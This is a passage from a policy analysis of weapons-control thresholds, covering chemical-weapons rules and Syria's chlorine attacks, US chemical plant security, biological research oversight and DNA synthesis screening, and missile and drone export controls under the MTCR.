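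Both lessons are sound, but neither is a strong argument about the convention's thresholds. The convention was not yet in force in 1995, and if it had been, Aum would not have declared its sarin plant. A lower threshold covers more honest companies, which could help only if one of them noticed a suspicious customer. Aum bought first-rate equipment for its plant on the open market.

The police had a better chance of stopping Aum than any inspector did. In 1989 members murdered a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1993 neighbours complained about the smell when the cult sprayed its anthrax from a roof. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack. Bleek concludes that a firm response to a group's early crimes may prevent worse ones later. For Aum, at least, the distinction between lower-level and catastrophic harm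 was artificial, since the same dozen or so people committed the murders and the mass attacks.

Seven months after the Tokyo attack, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) found that Aum still had substantial assets and thousands of devotees, and that the authorities were unsure whether they had eliminated its ability to make weapons.

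### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. It kept its chlorine, as every country does, because chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules. The rules for unlisted chemicals cover only organic chemicals, so they do not apply to chlorine either. A factory can make a million tonnes of it a year without declaring any to the OPCW.

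The Syrian air force then used chlorine as a weapon. In its fifth report, a team of OPCW (2026) investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a military helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder in an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 identified people and affecting dozens more, according to EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service. About a dozen people needed treatment after another cylinder hit Saraqib in February 2018, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town*. Two months later, two cylinders killed 43 people in Douma, according to Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack*.

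The general purpose criterion made all three attacks illegal, even though possessing chlorine is legal. Routine inspection could do nothing about them. The attacks were also the reverse of what the regime's designers assumed, because a government with an army chose to make small attacks with a cheap industrial chemical.

Adding chlorine to Schedule 3 would probably have made little difference. Producers of Schedule 3 chemicals report their output in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and a few missing cylinders would not move a plant into a different band. Inspectors would not have to trace the chlorine after it left the plant. The Syrian government could also buy as much as it wanted for its waterworks and give some to the air force.

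The ban did provide a legal basis for investigating attacks and assigning blame. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let it identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria, and its investigation team began work in June 2019. The team has also blamed a non-state actor, the Islamic State group, for a mustard gas attack on the town of Marea in 2015. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation.

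The Kafr Zeita finding came more than nine years after the attack, and by then rebels had overthrown President Bashar al-Assad. In February 2025 the OPCW's Director-General met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus. A member of the investigation team went with him, the first from the team to enter Syria, according to the OPCW (2026). Publicly blaming a government for chemical attacks may deter other governments from carrying them out, but it did not protect anyone in Douma.

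### Criminal law and sales rules

The convention relies on national law to bind everyone other than governments. Each member must make it a crime for any person or company to do what the convention forbids governments to do, and must apply that law to its own citizens abroad. Britain did so through the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, according to DESNZ, the energy department that contains the country's national authority for the convention. Resolution 1540 imposes a similar duty on countries outside the convention. Members of the Australia Group also control exports of chemicals and equipment.

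A ban without a minimum quantity can cover minor crimes. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, spread irritant chemicals on the car, front door and letterbox of a former friend who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The friend suffered a slight burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court in effect added a harm threshold that the convention lacks, overturning her conviction because Congress had not clearly intended the law to cover a purely local crime.

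The European Union tries to prevent home-made bombs by restricting access to their ingredients. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars sellers from supplying certain explosives precursors to the public above set concentrations, unless the buyer has a licence from a government that offers one. Businesses must show that they need the precursors for their trade. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours.

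The EU rule sets limits by concentration, not tonnage, so it can apply to a single bottle. This makes it useful against an individual bomb-maker, who buys small amounts from sellers with no reason to break the law. But the regulation covers explosives, not poisons, and a group with front companies, as Aum had, could pose as a legitimate trade buyer.

### The lapse of American plant security

Thieves and saboteurs can also target chemical plants directly. From 2007 the United States guarded against this through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which covered about 300 chemicals, including chlorine, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*. Companies reported their holdings to the Department of Homeland Security, which identified the sites where an attack would do the most damage. By 2023 it had designated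 about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities, or 7 per cent, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*. Those sites had to meet 18 security standards and accept inspections.

In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409–1 to renew CFATS. Senator Rand Paul then blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported, and the programme's legal authority expired on 28 July. Kelly Murray, the official in charge of the programme, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that this left the country without a regulatory programme for chemical security for the first time in 15 years. Representative Laurel Lee proposed reviving CFATS through the annual defence bill, according to 3E, a firm that advises on chemical regulation. CFATS was still defunct in September 2026, when GAO published its review.

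Owners now decide how much security they need. The responsible agency within Homeland Security, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), offers less voluntary help than before. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later, and it has stopped most on-site assessments.

Companies and officials told GAO that the worst loss from the end of CFATS was staff vetting. The program had checked about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot see, and found 13 who were on it. The checks cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. A match does not prove that someone was planning an attack, but the price is low if even one of the 13 was. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, which Homeland Security rejected, pointing out that it no longer had CFATS's legal framework.

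The effect of the lapse on security is unknown. CISA had not assessed it by June 2026, and GAO found the old programme's data too unreliable to analyse.

### The argument over lower thresholds

One argument for lowering the convention's thresholds is that if a poison can kill people in kilogram amounts, the authorities should at least know who makes it by the tonne. A site that produces 29 tonnes of phosgene a year currently does not have to declare it to the OPCW, although phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas. Requiring buyers as well as producers to declare Schedule 3 chemicals would close another gap.

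The industry replies that small producers would have to pay for record-keeping and inspections, though few of them could supply an army. It adds that inspectors might learn a valuable process, and that strict enforcement in one country could send orders to another. The negotiators accepted much of this. The convention requires the OPCW to avoid undue intrusion, and requires members to apply the rules without hampering economic development or the international exchange of chemicals. Britain brought the convention into force after what DESNZ calls intensive consultations with its chemical industry.

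Trade can also be a reason to accept controls. Members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the convention, so chemical exporters have a strong reason to want their government to join. American manufacturers supported ratification in 1997 partly for this reason. In *Congress Must Act*, the American Chemistry Council asks for the return of CFATS, a programme that regulated its members, because it gave them access to terrorist vetting and help with cyber threats. The industry therefore accepts some regulation, and its objections carry more weight against rules that give companies nothing in return.

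The cap on inspections would also limit what lower thresholds could achieve. If they doubled the number of declared sites in the hypothetical country from 400 to 800, it would still receive at most 20 inspections a year, so the average site would be inspected every 40 years instead of every 20. The OPCW would receive more declarations, but it could not carry out more inspections there unless members raised the cap and paid for extra inspectors.

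A national regulator can catch small thefts and suspicious purchases more easily than an international one because it can require sellers to phone the police the same day. An annual declaration to The Hague, due up to 90 days after the year ends, would arrive much too late.

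## Biology: dangerous-agent lists, research oversight and DNA screening

Thresholds in kilograms or tonnes make little sense for living agents, because bacteria and viruses multiply. A thief who takes part of a vial can grow more, and the laboratory's inventory may still look complete. Toxins, the poisons that some organisms produce, do not multiply, so the amount still matters for them.

Skill and access matter more than quantity, and a single trained employee may have both. Governments have responded with several layers of control:

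| Control | Harm it addresses | Actor it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Any hostile use of a biological agent or toxin | States |
| Australia Group export controls | Weapons programmes that need foreign supplies | Governments and terrorists buying from abroad |
| US select agent rules | Severe harm to people, livestock or crops | Thieves, and employees with access |
| US policy on risky research | Serious public harm from an agent that research has made more dangerous | Scientists who mean well |
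| Screening of DNA orders | Misuse of genetic material from dangerous agents | Any customer, anywhere |

### The Soviet programme and the anthrax letters

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, and then broke it by running a secret weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

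In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and another 17 fell ill. The FBI put the damage at more than $1 billion, and a contaminated sorting office in Washington stayed closed for two years. In 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He had died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

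If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, he was an individual with access to a state's resources. He had worked with anthrax for decades in a government laboratory, and his job gave him the material. The case is therefore strong evidence that insiders are dangerous, but it shows little about what an amateur could do. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than Ivins but no comparable experience, and its biological attacks harmed nobody.

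The Soviet programme shows what biological weapons a state can build, but its only well-documented victims were Soviet citizens killed by accident. Controls aimed only at deliberate attacks by hostile governments would not have covered the Sverdlovsk accident or the anthrax letters.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has more than 185 members. It bans biological agents and toxins under a general purpose criterion, as the chemical treaty does for poisons, and it has no list of agents or minimum amount. Members must also stop anyone on their territory from doing what the treaty forbids.

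The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and its support unit has only a handful of staff. Members are supposed to report each year on their high-security laboratories and biodefence work, but many do not. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Russia tried both in 2022, alleging that the United States ran a weapons programme in Ukraine. The Council rejected its request for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour.

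From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets. Harris writes that American biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies had opposed inspections of their sites.

The American objection had some force. An inspector who finds a fermenter in a vaccine plant learns very little, since the plant needs one anyway, and a government could destroy a suspicious culture before the inspector arrived. But visits would probably have been of some use against Biopreparat, which needed large factories and thousands of staff to make an arsenal. Inspections would be much less likely to catch a small team, and the convention leaves small teams to national law.

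Governments can also check their own work. Harris cites a US Defense Department group that reviews the department's biological projects for compliance with the convention. Such reviews are useful because defensive and offensive research can look alike, but they do little to reassure other countries.

### Export controls

The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq used imported ingredients to make chemical weapons, and added biological items in the early 1990s. Its members are now 42 countries and the European Union. Besides pathogens and toxins, they control nine categories of equipment, according to Harris's 2016 count. Controls on some equipment, such as fermenters, apply only at or above a set size, the closest equivalent in the biological rules to the tonnage thresholds for chemicals.

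If one member refuses an export, the others agree to consult it before allowing essentially the same sale. Members also control unlisted items if the exporter knows or has been told that the buyer wants them for a weapon.

These rules are suited to hindering a government that has to buy industrial equipment abroad. They do little to stop someone who already works in a well-equipped laboratory, because nothing crosses a border. Many pathogens also occur in nature, and many countries outside the group have their own biotechnology industries.

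### Select agents: people and laboratories

In 1995 an American with extremist connections ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Possessing them was not in itself a crime. Congress responded in 1996 by controlling transfers of listed agents, and it extended the controls to possession after the anthrax letters. A laboratory must now register before it can hold a "select agent", one of about 60 pathogens and toxins that the US health and agriculture departments consider a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and federal inspectors visit the laboratory.

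A researcher may hold a small amount of most listed toxins without registering, but the rules apply to any amount of a listed living agent, except for weakened strains that regulators have excluded.

An FBI check looks for things like serious criminal convictions, and Ivins would probably have passed. A panel of behavioural experts reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous select agents have also had to assess staff for suitability and keep monitoring them for signs of trouble. This addresses insider threats more directly, but it relies on colleagues to report one another.

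The list does not cover every agent people have used in attacks. In 1984 followers of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed none. Salmonella is not a select agent, and adding it would make little sense because hospitals and food laboratories handle it constantly. Criminal law covers such attacks, and public health officials often have to discover them.

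### Research policy: from fifteen agents to any agent

Select agent rules control who may work in a laboratory, but they were not designed to judge whether an experiment there is worth its risks. In 2011 news emerged that two teams had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. In 2012 the US government adopted a policy requiring extra review of federally funded research that used any of 15 listed agents and toxins and could have any of seven worrying effects, such as making an agent easier to spread.

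A list of 15 agents is easy to apply, but it leaves out mild viruses that research might make dangerous. In 2017 the government therefore introduced a separate review of projects considered for health department funding, based on whether they were likely to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. A 2024 policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, combined the two approaches, with a longer list of agents and a separate category for pathogens with pandemic potential.

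President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. The order called for an end to "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes an agent more harmful, and directed officials to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was released on 28 July, almost eleven months after that deadline. It describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a "risk-based approach".

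The new policy can apply to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
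- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include trade losses in an important farm commodity and a surge of patients that impairs the health system. Both are much less severe than a pandemic. The government thus applies to biology the kind of economic test that the NRC refuses to apply to radioactive sources.

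Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both conditions. If a project only has the potential to meet them, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh its risks and benefits and draw up a plan to prevent the dangerous outcome. A single federal review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. If an approved experiment turns out to be dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to report it, both the scientist and the institution can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

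#### Too broad or too vague?

The consequence test closes the gap that the list left, but it requires scientists to forecast the social effects of experiments they have not done. Scientists also make the first judgment of their own proposals, and because they want the grant, they have a reason to decide that a project is harmless. The government evidently saw this problem, since the review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared safe.

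Even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a Johns Hopkins biosecurity specialist, says the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that closing down broad categories of work would slow the US response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

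Some evidence supports the fear of overreach. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, suspended 40 projects under the executive order. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list, because it included bacterial and fungal projects that posed minimal risk to the public. These suspensions came before the new definition, so they show how officials applied the order rather than how the review body will decide. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the projects remain suspended until the agencies issue their guidance and set up the review system. Guidance was due in November 2026, and institutions have until January 2027 to create their committees.

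One of the policy's two large exemptions covers purely computational work, including designing new agents on a computer, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a group of officials will monitor AI's effect on biology instead of restricting it.

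The ban also does not cover privately funded research. An institution that receives federal money must report any such work it does with other funds, but a company with no federal money is only encouraged to adopt similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping this research everywhere would take a new law.

Biosafety rules cover accidents in more ordinary research. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the agency's guidelines from genetic engineering to all biological hazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. Comments closed on 19 October.

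### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that build it to a written sequence, and some laboratories have benchtop machines that can make it themselves. This weakens controls that depend on securing samples, because a customer might obtain the genetic material of a dangerous agent without getting it from a registered laboratory. DNA screening is aimed at buyers with some skill but no access to samples, whom the other controls mostly do not cover.

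To screen a DNA order, a supplier uses software to compare it with known "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether the order fits their work. It may still fill an order that matches, since vaccine developers, for example, have good reasons to buy such sequences.

The definition of a sequence of concern has widened, much as research policy has. American rules began with sequences from regulated agents. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework also asked suppliers to work towards screening for other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism they came from.

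Length is the other threshold. The government's first guidance, in 2010, recommended looking for matches over 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The current figure is 50. Pure coincidence is not a problem even at that length, because each position can hold any of four letters:

4⁵⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sequences

False alarms arise mainly because harmless organisms share stretches of DNA with their dangerous relatives, and a shorter length threshold flags more of these matches. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders, one of them from a malicious buyer, and the software flags 1 per cent, including that one. Staff would have to investigate 10,000 orders to find it, and the other 9,999 would come from customers who had done nothing wrong. The customer check therefore matters as much as the software. Suppliers that skip both can charge less.

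### Who must screen in late 2026

The United States relied on voluntary guidance from 2010, which the industry used to write its own standards. The 2024 framework would have made screening a condition of federal research funding. The executive order of May 2025 overturned that plan and left the future of screening uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

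The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* It will take full effect in October 2027. Anyone spending federal life sciences money must then buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must:

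- put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify their customers
- report flagged orders to federal authorities
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Suppliers mostly vouched for themselves under the old framework, but NIST will now test them, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. A buyer who breaks the rules risks losing federal funding for up to five years.

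Screening will be mandatory for federally funded buyers, but no federal law requires every American supplier to screen, so companies, private laboratories and individuals can still buy from one that does not. This limit is odd if the worry is malicious customers, since a university scientist with a federal grant already has a supervisor and a safety committee. The best defence of the policy is that federal money is a large part of the market, so suppliers may find it simpler to screen everyone. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes they will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). But NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

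Gronvall also notes in the same article that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover benchtop machines already in use, though it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. NIST's duties depend on available funding, which is uncertain.

Support for a law is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA suppliers in signing an open letter that asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories warned that AI could weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept most people from obtaining biological weapons. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are pending. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one that covers all suppliers and to pass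 it early in 2027. A new Congress convenes that January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill not passed by then.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In August 2026 the government was planning tighter controls on the use of AI in gene synthesis, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026). The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member governments must approve before it becomes law.

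American rules may have some effect abroad before those plans do. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, even without a treaty. That seems plausible for large exporters, but less so for a small company that sells only in its own country.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security. It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applied to the firms that screen, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would meet effective screening about 72 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). That would be a real obstacle for someone impulsive or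 careless. A patient, well-informed buyer would instead look for a supplier that does not screen, which is the main argument for covering every supplier by law.

### Pandemic agents or likelier weapons

Many specialists want biological controls to concentrate on agents that could cause a pandemic. A toxin can hurt only the people it reaches, and so can an agent that does not pass from person to person. A contagious agent has no such limit. If each infected person infects two others and nothing slows the spread, the twentieth round of infection alone produces about a million cases:

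2²⁰ = 1,048,576

An attacker's resources matter less once an outbreak has begun, and a laboratory accident could do as much damage as an attack. Only a small share of research could produce an agent capable of causing an outbreak, so governments could regulate that share strictly and leave most biologists alone.

However, small groups have mostly used agents that do not spread widely between people. The Oregon commune used a food-poisoning bacterium, the 2001 attacker used anthrax, which does not normally spread between people, and several American criminals have posted letters containing ricin. A group with a grievance against particular people has little use for a disease that could kill its own members. Toxins and non-contagious agents also suit less ambitious attackers, who can frighten a whole country by killing a few people.

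Counting deaths favours the case for pandemic agents. The anthrax letters killed five people, or 0.2 a year if spread over 25 years. A hypothetical engineered pandemic that killed ten million people would match that toll even if its annual probability were tiny:

0.2 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 50 million

Few specialists would put the risk that low, though nobody can measure it. The death toll also leaves out most of the damage in 2001, including the closure of buildings and the cost of cleaning them.

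The two positions conflict less if each layer of control has its own target. Research review can sensibly focus narrowly on pandemics, because a committee can examine a few unusual experiments closely. Locks and staff checks need a wider focus, since anthrax would come off the select agent list if the rules covered only agents that could cause a pandemic. American policy on research has moved in nearly the opposite direction. Officials have now extended a ban meant for the most dangerous work to any agent that could seriously disrupt a hospital system or a farm export.

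Some measures work regardless of the agent or who releases it. Gronvall calls DNA screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural outbreak.

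## Missiles, drones and small arms

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles and drones that could carry a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Other regimes cover the weapons themselves. Seven industrialised countries announced the MTCR in April 1987, and it now has 35 members. It is voluntary and has no inspectors. Members agree on a list of missiles, drones, parts and machinery, and each licenses or refuses exports under its own law. The strictest rules apply to any missile or drone that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km.

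Most weapons that kill people are far smaller. In Ukraine, soldiers wearing video goggles steer explosive drones that typically carry a kilogram or two for 10 to 20 km. Rifles and pistols do not deliver any of the payloads the regime is concerned with.

### 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres

In the early 1980s, American officials worried about Soviet sales of Scud missiles in the Middle East, and about countries such as Iraq and Brazil that had both missile and nuclear programmes. A Pentagon working group met in June 1983 to decide which missiles to control. Speier (1995), a former Defense Department official, wrote a first-hand history of the negotiations, and CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, by Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reprints his account of the numbers:

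- **500 kg.** A staff member at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest nuclear warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg.
- **300 km.** The group looked at Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. A planner there would want launchers well behind the border and targets well beyond it.
- **10 km.** The group also proposed a limit on accuracy, because a 20-kiloton bomb that missed by more than this would do much less damage to a spread-out city.

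The regime applied the first two thresholds to whole missiles and the accuracy threshold only to guidance systems. In 1987 the Scud was the only widely sold ballistic missile above those two thresholds. All three were aimed at a government with a crude first bomb and a hostile neighbor.

| | Can deliver | Export rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Category I** | 500 kg or more over at least 300 km | Strong presumption of refusal | Scud missile, American MQ-9 Reaper drone |
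| **Category II** | A smaller payload over at least 300 km | Case by case | Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone |
| **Neither** | Nothing as far as 300 km | Usually none under the MTCR | Battlefield quadcopter |

Category I also includes major parts such as rocket stages, and Category II includes many components with civilian uses. According to the 1993 guidelines, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces, a system that contains a Category I part normally falls in Category I too. Members may approve Category I exports only rarely, and may never export a factory for making Category I systems.

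The presumption of refusal applies whatever the buyer wants the rocket for. This is hard on countries with space programmes, but the MTCR describes the technology in a satellite launcher as virtually identical to that in a ballistic missile. If exporters judged each buyer's purpose, they would have to trust promises that buyers could later break.

### Lighter payloads

A chemical or biological warhead can weigh much less than an early nuclear one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed such warheads for several of its missiles. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector 2018) describes three changes that the MTCR's members made in response in 1992 and 1993. They expanded the regime's purpose to cover chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. They added missiles with a range of 300 km or more to Category II,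 whatever their payload. They also applied the presumption of refusal to missiles of any size if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends them for weapons of mass destruction.

The last change added a test of intent to a regime based on measurements. The test depends on the quality of the exporter's intelligence about the buyer, but engineers cannot evade it by changing a missile's design. Category II now also covers some drones that can spray more than 20 litres of liquid, so the regime can control a short-range crop-sprayer that falls outside Resolution 1540's definition of delivery systems.

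### Trading payload for range

A missile has no single range. With a lighter warhead, the same fuel gives it more speed and it flies further. For a simple single-stage missile, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity while the engine burns:

speed when the fuel runs out = exhaust speed × ln(launch weight ÷ weight without fuel)

range ≈ speed² ÷ 9.81

Suppose a hypothetical missile weighs 1,000 kg empty, holds 1,700 kg of fuel and has an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second.

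| Payload | Launch weight | Speed (metres per second) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 3,500 kg | 1,529 | 238 km |
| 500 kg | 3,200 kg | 1,743 | 310 km |
| 300 kg | 3,000 kg | 1,923 | 377 km |

A seller could truthfully advertise this missile as carrying 800 kg for 238 km, too short a range for Category I, or 300 kg for 377 km, too light a payload. The buyer could fit a 500 kg warhead and reach 310 km. The regime therefore classifies a missile by its capability, regardless of the advertised payload. The Nautilus Institute, which studies security in Asia, notes that suppliers were urged to treat borderline cases cautiously, because a buyer can easily modify many missiles with lighter payloads to exceed the Category I threshold.

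That deals with misleading brochures, but a manufacturer can still build a missile just below the rule's thresholds. Russia's Iskander-E, the export version of a missile its own army uses, carries 480 kg for 280 km. Its payload is 96 per cent of the Category I threshold, which keeps it out of that category but is still within Livermore's estimate for a first nuclear warhead. India and Russia advertised a range of 290 km for their BrahMos cruise missile, and India began testing longer-range versions after it joined the MTCR in 2016. Any fixed threshold, including a lower one, would encourage manufacturers to build just below it.

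### Large drones under a missile rule

The original guidelines treated drones like missiles because an unmanned aircraft can fly a warhead to a target. They exempted manned aircraft, including fighters that can carry nuclear bombs. Exports of the Reaper, a drone that carries about 1,700 kg, therefore faced a presumption of refusal that F-16 exports did not.

By 2017 American manufacturers were losing sales to foreign rivals, and the United States began asking the other members to relax the rule. Ford (2020), the assistant secretary of state responsible, recounts the effort in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. The members did not agree, so in July 2020 the United States alone reinterpreted the guidelines to treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. The change covered the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk, according to the Arms Control Association's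 *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*.

The speed limit roughly separates surveillance drones from fast cruise missiles, but the war in Ukraine has shown that a slow drone can serve the same purpose as a cruise missile. The propeller-driven Shahed flies at under 200 km/h, and Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with large numbers of them.

President Biden kept the 2020 policy. In January 2025 he gave officials more freedom to approve Category I exports, including missiles, to certain partners, though the presumption of refusal remained. In September 2025 the Trump administration went further for drones, announcing that it would review their export much as it reviews that of fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an unnamed official who said this would make the United States "the premier drone provider" instead of Turkey and China. According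 to Al-Monitor (2025), the change opened the way to selling Saudi Arabia more than 100 Reaper drones, and allies in Europe and the Pacific were also interested.

Karako argues that refusing to sell drones encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own and left buyers to China, which attaches fewer conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) says that two RAND reports also played down the danger that a buyer would turn a surveillance drone into a cruise missile. Since fighters are exempt, the old rule on Reapers seems to have done little to prevent a nuclear attack.

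The precedent is more worrying. In 2018 Vann Van Diepen, who had led American policy on the MTCR for years, warned that relaxing the rule for drones could legitimise doing the same for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, because armies increasingly use those too. Karako now makes that argument. He wants a presumption of approval for close allies that covers missiles and help with building factories. A ballistic missile is much harder to stop than a Reaper, and an ally that receives a factory becomes a new supplier, whose later governments may have different allies.

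### Small drones in Ukraine and Mosul

A $500 drone can destroy a $5 million tank, and the MTCR's logic of payload and range "captures none of that", complains DroneXL (2026), a trade publication. This is true, but the drone could not lift a nuclear warhead off the ground. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that drones below both categories are not MTCR-controlled. (The bureau licenses American exports of dual-use goods.)

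Ukraine's Defence Ministry says Ukrainian drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). Armies tend to overstate enemy losses, but other sources also attribute most casualties to drones. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, attributes 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties to them. AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reports that a Latvian intelligence service gives the same range for both sides. Euromaidan Press' *Tanks hide, evacuations take days, and drones cause 80% of casualties* (2026) puts the share at under 10 per cent four years earlier.

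The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) records at least 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured in October 2026. Long-range missiles and drones caused 55 per cent of these casualties, and short-range drones caused 19 per cent (68 killed and 380 injured). The MTCR covers many of the long-range weapons, but export rules cannot stop Russia from firing weapons it makes itself or buys from Iran and North Korea, which are not members.

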